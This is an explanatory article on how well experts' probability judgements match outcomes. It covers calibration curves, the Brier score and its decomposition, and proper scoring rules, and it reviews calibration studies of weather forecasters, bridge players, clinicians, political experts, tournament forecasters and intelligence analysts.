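# How Well Experts' Probability Judgements Match Outcomes, and What Self-Rated Confidence Adds to Forecasting Surveys

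## What does it mean for a probability judgement to be well calibrated?

A probability judgement is a person's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely something is, such as rain tomorrow, a bridge needing repair within ten years, or a government falling. Forecasting surveys collect these estimates from experts, mostly on matters where nobody has enough data to calculate an answer. Intelligence agencies and engineers have used expert probabilities for decades. More recently, researchers have asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) similar questions, such as when machines will manage some task or how likely a very bad outcome is. Many surveys also ask respondents how confident they are in their estimates or how much they had thought about the subject before.

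Readers of a forecasting survey want to know whether to believe its probabilities, and whether the experts' self-rated confidence helps identify the better ones. Answering either question requires comparing probabilities with outcomes, which is difficult because an estimate is a number like 70%, while the event either happens or does not. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen, and the same holds for every other probability she uses.

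### One forecast and a hundred

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, starts from the "subjective" view of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On that view, a probability is a person's degree of belief in a proposition whose truth they do not yet know. Because it describes a state of mind, there is no correct probability to check it against, only whether the proposition eventually turns out to be true. Two doctors who have seen different test results may give the same patient a 40% and a 70% chance of recovery without either having made a mistake.

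The outcome of a single event is usually little evidence of whether a forecast was good. A person who gives an event a 70% chance also gives a 30% chance that it won't happen, so she isn't proved wrong if it doesn't. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A long run of forecasts provides much stronger evidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a judge who gives a probability of 70% to each of 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. Something is clearly wrong with those judgements as a group.

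A hundred forecasts are enough for a serious test of calibration. If a well-calibrated person gives 70% to each of a hundred independent events, the number that happen will lie between 61 and 79 about 19 times out of 20. It will be 50 or fewer only about twice in 100,000 such sets, so 50 hits would be strong evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. The events must be independent because a hundred forecasts that all depend on the result of one election test calibration only about as well as one forecast would.

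### The calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an investigator collects many probability judgements on questions whose answers she knows or will soon know. She groups the judgements into bands, such as 60% to 69%, and calculates the share of propositions in each band that turned out true. She then plots that share on the vertical axis against the band's average probability on the horizontal axis. If the judgements are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal, so in a band with an average probability of 30%, 30% of the propositions turned out true.

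Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are more extreme than the observed frequencies justify. A forecaster is overconfident at both ends of the scale if events she rates at 90% happen 75% of the time and events she rates at 10% happen 25% of the time. Her calibration curve is then flatter than the diagonal. Underconfidence means stating probabilities that are not extreme enough, which makes the curve steeper than the diagonal. For example, events she rates at 70% might happen 85% of the time, and events she rates at 30% only 15% of the time.

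A forecaster's probabilities can also be too high, or too low, across the whole scale. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, call these biases overprediction and underprediction. A doctor who says 30% where the true frequency is 10%, and 90% where it is 70%, overpredicts both times, but only the 90% is too extreme. In many laboratory studies, the subject picks one of two answers (absinthe is a liqueur, or a precious stone) and then gives the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. On that half of the scale, a number that is too high is also too extreme, which is why psychologists often call it "overconfidence" whenever average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

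An early comparison of this kind comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set 85 rain forecasts against the weather that followed. Rain fell in 7% of the cases where the forecast was below 20%, and in 50% of the cases where it was 80% or more. The forecaster evidently knew something about when it would rain, but his top numbers promised far more than they delivered. Brier's advice was to adjust the scale. (Weather forecasters later became the standard example of a well-calibrated group.)

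### How little a short record proves

Each point on a calibration curve is based on the forecasts in one probability band, and there are often few of them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes ten independent forecasts at 90%. The chance that all ten come true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. There is therefore about a 26% chance that two or more fail, which would give the person a hit rate of 80% or lower and make them look overconfident on the curve.

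An overconfident forecaster can also look well calibrated by chance. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time in the long run will still get nine or ten right in about 38% of sets of ten. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish this person from a calibrated one. A hundred are usually enough, because a calibrated person would get 80 or fewer right in only about one in 500 sets of a hundred.

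Adding respondents to a survey does not make up for having few questions. If a thousand people answer the same five questions, the survey has a thousand sets of opinions but only five outcomes to compare them with. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that one or two deceptive items can then distort the results for everybody. Their example is the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people may get wrong for the same reason. They recommend using a large number of questions, which is hard to do for forecasts about distant events.

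### Resolution, and a score for both

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated over a long period and still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the year, but her forecasts will not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. They lack resolution, the extent to which a forecaster's different probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful, and that useful forecasts tend to be close to 0% or 100%.

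His score takes in both qualities. For N forecasts of yes-or-no events, with p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 0, one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Some forecasting tournaments still do this, so a published score of 0.3 may be mediocre or fairly good depending on the version.

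In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Write nₖ for the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ for their stated probability, fₖ for the share of them that came true, and f for the share that came true overall (the base rate). Then:

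Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − f)²
- uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. Because it squares the gaps, it doesn't show whether the forecaster's probabilities were too high or too low, but the calibration curve does. Resolution, which lowers the score, grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

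Take a forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80%, of which six come true, and ten at 30%, of which three come true.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8² = 2.80 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3² = 2.10 |

The squared errors total 4.90, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.245. Her 30% forecasts matched the observed frequency and her 80% forecasts were 20 points too high, so reliability is ½ × 0.2² = 0.020. Nine of the twenty events happened, a base rate of 45%, and the two groups' frequencies, 30% and 60%, are each 15 points from that, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.020 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.245, the Brier score.

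Someone who says 45% to all twenty questions has a reliability term of zero, since 45% of the events happened, and a resolution of zero, since she has only one group. Her score is therefore the uncertainty term alone, 0.2475. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a person a "base rate judge", and she is the usual baseline for judging other forecasters. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. The forecaster in the table, who did know something about which events would happen, beats her by only 0.0025, because overconfidence at 80% cancelled nearly all the benefit of that knowledge. Brier pointed out, however, that forecasters aren't given the base rate in advance, and that estimating it well takes some skill.

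The two faults also differ in how easily someone else can repair them. If the forecaster in the table had said 60% where she said 80%, her score would have been 0.225, and an analyst who knows her habits could make that change for her. A guide to forecast verification by the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert states that statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but cannot add resolution, because relabelling the groups will not separate cases that the forecaster failed to separate. The figure of 0.225 is somewhat optimistic, since the correction uses outcomes that nobody had when the forecasts were made. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds more generally that the split, when computed from a finite record, makes the score that recalibration could reach look better than it is.

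Nearly all expert surveys mix different kinds of questions. Unlike the base rate of rainy days, the base rate of "yes" across questions on elections, epidemics and share prices depends on how the questions are phrased. Merkle and Hartman point out that the parts of the Brier score change with the phrasing. If we reverse the ten questions at 30% in the table, so that each asks whether the event will *fail* to happen, the forecaster now says 70% and seven of the ten come true. Her Brier score is still 0.245 and her reliability term is still 0.020, but the base rate is now 65% and her resolution drops from 0.0225 to 0.0025, even though her knowledge has not changed. Comparing forecasters on the total score is therefore safer than comparing them on its parts, provided that they all answered the same questions.

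### Why squared errors: proper scoring rules

Brier worried that forecasters would "play the system", announcing whatever number gave the best expected score instead of the number they believed. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster can never improve her expected score by stating something other than her real belief, and as strictly proper if every other statement makes it worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes that an event has probability q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The plain distance between p and y looks like an equally sensible penalty, but it fails the test: with a belief of 70%, an honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.42, and a false claim of 100% has one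 of only 0.30. Under that rule everyone should exaggerate. (Gneiting and Raftery count scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Most recent work counts them as losses, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the Brier score is a loss.)

### Three things called "confidence"

In surveys, "confidence" refers to several different kinds of answer, and only some of them can be put through the tests above. Often it means the probability itself. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed a tournament in which a confidence judgement reflected how sure forecasters were that they knew what would happen. The paper compared this confidence with accuracy and treated self-rated expertise (respondents' own judgement of how much they know about the subject) as a separate matter.

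When the unknown is a quantity, such as a cost or a year, respondents usually express confidence through the width of a range. They give a lower and an upper limit and claim to be, for example, 90% sure that the true value lies between them. Over many questions, 90% of those ranges should contain the true value. Overprecision, which is very common, means giving ranges too narrow to contain the true value as often as claimed. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues had earlier found that 98% ranges, which should miss 2% of true values, missed between 20% and 50%. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, has the same weakness as calibration, because a respondent can reach exactly 90% with nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, none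 of which is informative.

Moore and Healy distinguish overprecision from two other errors that are also called overconfidence. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others. Moore and Healy also note that overestimation can't be told apart from overprecision in the common experiment where people choose between two answers and give the probability that they are right. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overrates both their performance on that item and the precision of their knowledge.

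A confidence rating is a separate answer, given alongside an estimate, about how sure the respondent is of that estimate, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Its meaning is fairly natural when the estimate is a best guess at a quantity, since a high rating should go with a small error, but much less clear when the estimate is a probability. A person who answers 50% has already said that she does not know whether the event will happen, so it is not obvious what a rating of "very confident" could add.

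Self-rated confidence can add information to a probability, as an old example with two urns shows. Both urns hold only black and white balls. Nobody has drawn from the first. Someone has drawn a million balls from the second, putting each back, and half were black. For the next ball from either urn, 50% for black is a reasonable answer, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. But if a ball is then drawn from the first urn and is black, a person who began by thinking every mixture equally likely should move to 67%, while one more black ball from the second urn should move her by less than a millionth. She could therefore reasonably call herself very confident in the original 50% for the second urn, but not in the 50% for the first.

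With real questions, knowing the field, having evidence on the question and holding a stable estimate do not always go together. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) describe an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance, which may come from a rigorous study that found the race even or from never having looked into it. Suppose a historian of the country, who has seen no polls this year, also says 50%. Asked "How confident are you in your answer?" on a scale from 1 to 5, she might tick 5 because she knows the field, or 2 because she has little evidence on this race or because the next poll would change her mind. All three are honest readings of the question.

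A person's confidence can even be high in one sense and low in another. A specialist estimating the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 may think the evidence is thin but expect that another month of study wouldn't change her estimate. She should then give a low rating for evidence and a high one for stability. Friedman and Zeckhauser accordingly divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. They treat expertise in the field as one thing that makes evidence more reliable, but the example of the historian shows that knowing a field is different from having evidence on a particular question.

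Standard decision theory requires only the probability for a single bet that one must take now, so a wager on black is worth the same with either urn. When the decision can wait, it also matters how much the probability might change, since there is little point in gathering information that will not change it. Stated confidence can also affect political decisions. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could give this judgement only "low confidence" because his analysts had found none of the programme's other parts. Bush decided against a strike and gave the low confidence as a reason.

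Intelligence agencies routinely attach such labels, and a research note from the US National Intelligence University reports that the labels confuse both analysts and readers, partly because agencies define them differently. The confusion seems to come more from the labels than from the people using them. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They separately varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether further work might change the estimate. Each of the three separately affected how the officials judged the decision. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, without special training, could consistently tell the three apart when making their own forecasts. Survey respondents can evidently answer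 a more exact question than "How confident are you?"

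## How well do experts' probabilities match what happens?

Testing calibration requires many forecasts and a later check of their outcomes, and few professions provide both. In 2002, Koehler and colleagues noted that relatively few studies had tested theories of probability judgement on experts in their natural environment. Fifteen years later, Moore and colleagues found that good field tests were still scarce.

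In existing studies, experts' probabilities match outcomes well in some fields and badly in others. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review studies in which weather forecasters, bridge players and forecasters of horse races and interest rates did very well, while clinical psychologists and the maize judges in a 1923 study did badly.

### Weather forecasters

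The best-known record is that of American weather forecasters. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began to include a probability of rain in its public forecasts. This is the forecaster's own judgement, made after looking at computer models and other evidence, of how likely it is that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation will fall at a given point, usually the official rain gauge. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) used routine forecasts and special experiments to conclude that forecasters could state probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures reliably, meaning that the probabilities agreed with the observed frequencies. A later evaluation by Murphy and Brown, which Wright and colleagues describe, found the forecasters more accurate than the available statistical methods for some categories of weather.

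Moore and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.13 for the meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts. That is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but in a town where it rains on 15% of days, a forecaster who knew only the base rate would score about 0.13 too. Judging the meteorologists' calibration therefore requires comparing their probabilities with observed frequencies, as Murphy and Winkler did.

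Calibration looks much worse in small samples from the same profession. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment in the winter of 1972–73 in which nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave rain probabilities before and after seeing the output of a statistical procedure. The forecasters were better calibrated than the procedure in Seattle but worse in Great Falls. Overall calibration looked quite poor, but many points on the calibration curves represented only a few forecasts, and one winter in two offices is too little data to confirm or overturn the profession's reputation.

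Another experiment by Murphy and Winkler suggests that forecasters can be good at one question and confused by a closely related one. Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is rain in the area, so the probability for the area can't be lower than the highest probability for a gauge. It should usually be higher, since a shower can hit one suburb and miss another. On 685 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave the area exactly the same probability as the highest gauge, and on 59 they gave it a lower one. This shows that they had misunderstood at least one of the quantities, most likely the one for the whole area. It does not show miscalibration, because Murphy and Winkler had not yet compared these forecasts with the weather. In a separate survey of almost 700 forecasters, many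 used definitions of a rain probability that differed from the official one.

### Bridge, racing and blackjack

In contract bridge, four players compete in two pairs. Each hand starts with an auction that commits one player, the declarer, to winning at least a certain number of tricks. The declarer then plays the hand and either makes the contract or fails. A psychologist can ask for the probability of making the contract when the auction ends and learn the outcome a few minutes later.

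Gideon Keren's 1987 study of bridge players found experts almost perfectly calibrated and amateurs overconfident. Moore and colleagues cite it when they list bridge players among the many people prone to overconfidence, whereas Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite it when they name experienced bridge players among the exceptions. The first description fits Keren's amateurs, and the second fits his experts.

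Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the exercise with amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. They collected 2,318 predictions from 190 players, including declarers, their partners and their opponents. Contracts that players considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. Contracts that they considered impossible or very unlikely still succeeded about 40% of the time. The players were therefore overconfident at both ends of the scale. The contracts they favoured did succeed more often, but the success rate differed by only about 35 percentage points between the two ends.

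Paying players for accuracy did not reduce their errors, although the sums were modest. At two of the tournaments, the researchers picked three players at random and paid them up to 200 zloty each according to their Brier scores. At the other two, the three winners got 100 zloty whatever they had predicted. Wishful thinking does not explain the errors, because declarers, who had the most control over the result, gave much the same probabilities as the opponents trying to defeat them.

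The Warsaw study has fewer independent outcomes than predictions, because up to four predictions concerned the same contract. Players also made predictions on only about 12 of the 27 deals on average, and nobody knows how well they would have predicted the rest. The study supports Keren's finding on amateurs, but it had no expert group and so could not test his more striking result, that experts' probabilities matched outcomes almost perfectly.

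Other people who regularly deal with odds differ just as much. Kelly and Mandel count racetrack bettors among the groups with excellent calibration. But Wright and colleagues cite a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands every working week, judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people did. Long exposure to a kind of event is evidently not enough to ensure accurate judgement, even when the outcomes are easy to see.

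### Doctors and clinical trials

In medicine the evidence leans towards overconfidence. Kelly and Mandel list clinicians making diagnoses as overconfident, along with oncologists forecasting how well treatments would do in clinical trials, based on work by Benjamin and colleagues in 2022. A diagnosis concerns a fact that already exists and that a later test may settle, whereas a trial forecast concerns a future result that depends on the design of the trial as well as on the drug. If an oncologist's probabilities are too high on average, she may simply be overpredicting, and the average gap alone cannot show whether her probabilities are also too extreme.

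Moore and colleagues report that in a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, clinical psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they learned more about a patient's life history, but their accuracy did not increase to match. A psychologist who knew more about a patient could therefore be worse calibrated than one who knew less.

A doctor's probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. Wright and colleagues describe David Eddy's review of the medical literature on diagnosing breast cancer from X-rays, which found that physicians misunderstood how the chance of a positive result given cancer relates to other probabilities, such as the overall chance of cancer. In an invented example, 1% of the women examined have cancer, and the X-ray is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. Out of 10,000 women, 80 will have cancer and a positive result, and 990 will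 have a positive result without cancer, so the chance of cancer after a positive X-ray is 80/1,070, or about 7%. A doctor who confuses this with the 80% will be far too confident that a patient has cancer, however well she reads the image.

A doctor's forecasts are harder to score than a meteorologist's because the doctor acts on them. If she expects a patient to deteriorate and treats him, his recovery does not prove the forecast wrong. Wright and colleagues point out that weather forecasters do not have this problem, since they cannot change the chance of rain.

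### Political experts and a forecasting tournament

Studies of political forecasting have produced both the most discouraging evidence on experts and some of the most encouraging. The discouraging evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a long-running survey of people with professional knowledge of politics. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their fields.

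The forecasts behind these last two figures differ both in who made them and in how far ahead they were made, so comparing them cannot show whether specialist knowledge makes people overconfident. Tetlock compared accuracy more directly and found that people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise in the subject.

The encouraging evidence comes from a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency. Over three seasons of about nine months each, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The research team recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. About a quarter had doctorates, but nobody had selected them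 as experts on the topics. To keep the questions hard, IARPA tried to exclude events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

Moore and colleagues measured a forecaster's confidence as the highest probability she gave to any outcome. If she gave three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, her confidence was 50%, and she scored a hit if the first candidate won. Average confidence was 65.4% and the average hit rate was 63.3%, a gap of 2.1 points, though the paper's abstract gives it as 3%. Earlier reviews, mostly of studies that did not involve forecasting, had found an average gap of about 9 points.

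Much of the remaining overconfidence came from people who claimed certainty. Forecasters gave 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts came true 84% of the time. This 16-point shortfall adds about 1.2 points to the average gap across all forecasts, roughly half of the total. Forecasts of 95% came true more often, 90% of the time, so readers would have been wrong to trust a forecast of 100% more than one of 95%. The extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened.

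The team had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online groups of about 15, and to receive either an hour of probability training or none. The training warned against overconfidence and included a test with feedback.

| Condition | Average confidence | Hit rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
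| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork mainly by raising accuracy. The benefit of training lasted the whole season. Even people who worked alone without training had a gap less than half the usual 9 points, so training cannot explain most of the tournament's good result. Practice cannot explain it either, because forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one.

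The half-million forecasts covered only 344 questions, so they provide less evidence than half a million independent forecasts would. If all the forecasters had made the same choice on every question, and each question had counted equally, luck alone would typically have changed the hit rate by about 2.6 points from one set of 344 questions to another. The forecasters often disagreed, which reduces that figure. Still, an overall gap of 2 or 3 points is too small to prove that the same people would be overconfident on a new set of questions. This kind of luck has less effect on the differences between the four conditions, because all four drew on the same pool of questions.

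Moore and colleagues compare their forecasters to the meteorologists. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.14 in the last week before each question closed and 0.10 on the last day, against the meteorologists' 0.13. This comparison favours the tournament forecasters because it uses only their late forecasts. Questions were open for 114 days on average, and someone forecasting on 29 September whether something will happen by 30 September often needs only to have read the news. The calibration curve is better evidence because it covers forecasts from the whole time questions were open. Its points lie near the diagonal across most of the scale.

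As a question approached its closing date, the tournament forecasters' confidence and hit rates also rose by about the same amount, with confidence always slightly higher. Oskamp's psychologists, by contrast, had gained confidence from information that did little for their accuracy. Superforecasters, whom the team had selected for their very good records, did not produce the tournament result, because the published analysis leaves them out in the second and third years.

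### Intelligence analysts

Professional intelligence analysts forecast similar subjects but have tended to err the other way, towards underconfidence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found this pattern in a study of more than 2,000 forecasts. Kelly and Mandel add that related work found it strongest where analysts were likely to face heavy pressure to account for their judgements. However, a 1975 American study reported a small but consistent overconfidence in forecasts of military events, so underconfidence may not be typical of analysts everywhere.

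Underconfidence makes forecasts less useful. An analyst who says 65% when she could justify 90% withholds information, and a minister may then delay a decision that the evidence already supports. Someone who knew the analysts' track record could adjust for their underconfidence, but such records are rare. Moore and colleagues observe that formal intelligence reports seldom contain numerical probabilities.

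Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. In one, the analysts judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. The analysts were underconfident on the first kind and overconfident on the second, so whether they appeared too cautious or too bold depended on the form of the answer. The experiment does not test their professional judgement, because analysts do not forecast city populations at work.

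The analysts then took a three-to-four-hour commercial calibration course. Afterwards their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general without improving their sense of when they were right.

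### Ranges for temperatures and markets

Ranges need to be assessed separately because the form of the answer matters so much. Weather forecasters are again the most carefully documented professionals. Four of them forecast daily high and low temperatures in an experiment in Denver from August 1972 to March 1973. They had an average of 26 years' experience, according to a longer account by Murphy and Winkler, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974). Each forecaster began by naming a middle value that the temperature was equally likely to be above or below.

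Two of the forecasters then chose ranges to fit a fixed probability. To find the limits, each forecaster named a middle value, then the temperature that split the possibilities above it into two equally likely parts, and so on. The actual temperature fell within 60 of their 132 ranges at 50% (45%) and 97 of their 132 ranges at 75% (73%). With that many forecasts, a perfectly calibrated person would often miss the 50% target by 4 or 5 points through luck, so neither result is evidence of overprecision.

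The other two forecasters worked with ranges of fixed width and chose the probability. They gave 5°F ranges an average probability of 60%, but 46% of the 122 ranges contained the temperature. They gave 9°F ranges an average probability of 80%, and 66% contained it. Both gaps are about 14 points, at least three times what chance would typically produce if the forecasts were independent. They were not fully independent, because forecasts for the same day's high and low often miss together. When these two forecasters gave a 9°F range a 90% probability, it contained the temperature in 15 of 20 cases.

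The second pair claimed more confidence in narrower ranges. The first pair needed ranges averaging 6.2°F to be 50% sure and 11.7°F to be 75% sure, while the second pair claimed to be 60% sure of a 5°F range and 80% sure of a 9°F range. All four worked in the same office over the same months, so differences in the weather are unlikely to explain so large a contrast. But with only two people using each method, we can't tell whether the fixed width caused the overprecision or the second pair were just bolder.

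Murphy and Winkler compared the ranges given by the first pair of forecasters with ranges based only on the usual temperatures for the time of year. The forecasters' ranges were better calibrated and much narrower, so their good coverage did not come from making the ranges uselessly wide.

Even the second pair, with gaps of about 14 points, did far better than people in the research Moore and Healy summarise, whose 90% ranges fell more than 40 points short. Murphy and Winkler attribute this advantage to the forecasters' knowledge of the weather, since the subjects of most earlier experiments were not experts in what they were estimating.

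Some experts have been overconfident even in their own field. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey studied American corporate executives who gave 80% ranges for future stock-market returns, and Kelly and Mandel cite this work as evidence of overconfidence. Moore and colleagues count it among the few studies that followed forecasters over time, but consider its sampling sporadic and its number of judgements fairly small. Market forecasts also share outcomes more than most forecasts do, so a crash will make nearly every executive's range for that year miss. A fair test therefore needs many separate years, including calm ones.

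Other financial forecasts have been well calibrated, such as the interest-rate forecasts from a 1976 study that Wright and colleagues cite. Fields like finance, medicine and politics are therefore too broad for us to predict from the field alone how good a set of probabilities will be.

### The groups side by side

The table collects these results. A positive gap means confidence exceeded accuracy. For ranges, "observed" is the share that contained the true value. Where the studies above report only a direction, the last column shows it.

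| Group | Task | Stated | Observed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather forecasters | Rain | Whole scale | Close to stated | Near zero |
| Expert bridge players (Keren) | Making a contract | Whole scale | Close to stated | Near zero |
| Amateur bridge players (Krawczyk and Wilamowski) | Contracts thought certain or almost certain | 90–100% | About 75% | About 15 to 25 |
| Clinicians | Diagnoses | – | – | Overconfident |
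| Oncologists (Benjamin and colleagues) | Results of clinical trials | – | – | Overconfident |
| Political experts (Tetlock) | All forecasts | – | – | 12 |
| Political experts (Tetlock) | Long-term, own field | – | – | More than 20 |
| Intelligence analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | Forecasts at work | – | – | Underconfident |
| Tournament forecasters (Moore and colleagues) | World events, all forecasts | 65.4% | 63.3% | 2.1 |
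| Tournament forecasters (Moore and colleagues) | World events, "certain" forecasts | 100% | 84% | 16 |
| Denver forecasters, fixed probability | Temperature ranges | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Denver forecasters, fixed probability | Temperature ranges | 75% | 73% | 2 |
| Denver forecasters, fixed width | Temperature ranges | 60% | 46% | 14 |
| Denver forecasters, fixed width | Temperature ranges | 80% | 66% | 14 |
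| Corporate executives (Ben-David and colleagues) | Ranges for market returns | 80% | Less than stated | Overconfident |

The tasks differ in difficulty, which limits how large the gap can be, so the last column should not be read as a ranking of professions. A group that is right 95% of the time can be at most 5 points overconfident on average, compared with 40 points for a group that is right 60% of the time. This makes the tournament result more impressive, because IARPA had picked hard questions. A small gap on easy questions may be weak evidence of how well the forecasters would judge hard ones.

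Forecasters also differed in how freely they could choose what to forecast. A meteorologist on duty must give a probability of rain even when the weather is hard to predict. The average tournament forecaster answered 65 of the 344 questions. Forecasters who worked alone received the median score of others in their condition on any question they skipped, which gave them a reason to answer only where they expected to beat the median. If they chose well, the published accuracy is higher than it would have been had everyone answered every question. The effect on calibration is harder to guess, because people may skip questions on which they would have said 50% and been well calibrated.

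Depending on the row, "expert" can mean someone with a credential, years of practice or success at the task itself. Only some of the studies included non-experts for comparison. Researchers who have made that comparison have often found no clear advantage for the experts. Wright and colleagues examined nine studies that compared how experts and members of the public judged the risks of hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

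Of the forecasts in the table, Tetlock's long-term ones are the most similar to a survey of specialists about distant events in their own field. The meteorologists forecast the next day or two, and most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. Tetlock's long-term forecasts also have the largest average gap of any full set of forecasts with a figure in the table.

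## Why are some experts well calibrated and others overconfident?

An obvious explanation for why some experts are better calibrated than others is that they get regular chances to correct themselves. A meteorologist estimates the chance of rain hundreds of times a year and knows by the next evening whether it rained, while a political expert who forecasts events ten years ahead may have changed jobs or forgotten the forecast before anyone can check it. Other explanations concern the difficulty of the questions, the kind of evidence and the form of the answer. Some researchers also argue that much of the overconfidence in laboratory studies is a statistical illusion.

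### Learning from outcomes

Wright and colleagues call a field learnable if it gives experts enough background data and feedback on outcomes to correct their ideas of how it works. They add that experts must understand the subject and the rules of probability, and be able to answer in a familiar form. In one of their studies, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. American weather forecasters have all these advantages. They see a lot of data, get detailed feedback in every kind of weather, and practise putting numbers on their uncertainty.

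Evidence from other professions partly fits the feedback explanation. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who are also well calibrated, get timely feedback too. Tetlock's political experts lacked such feedback, but according to Moore and colleagues they also lacked training, practice with probabilities and rewards for accuracy, so their overconfidence can't be attributed to the lack of feedback alone. Intelligence analysts seldom get prompt feedback either, yet they have tended towards underconfidence, possibly because hedging protects them from blame. A lack of feedback may therefore leave miscalibration uncorrected without determining whether experts are overconfident or underconfident.

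Even prompt feedback can mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's example of a waiter who is too busy to serve everyone well, so he gives poor service to the customers he expects to tip badly. When they do tip badly, he concludes that he is a good judge of customers, though his service may have caused the bad tips. People also have to pay attention to outcomes to learn from them. The researchers who found blackjack dealers no better calibrated than lay people suggested that the dealers had no motive to notice how often particular hands came up.

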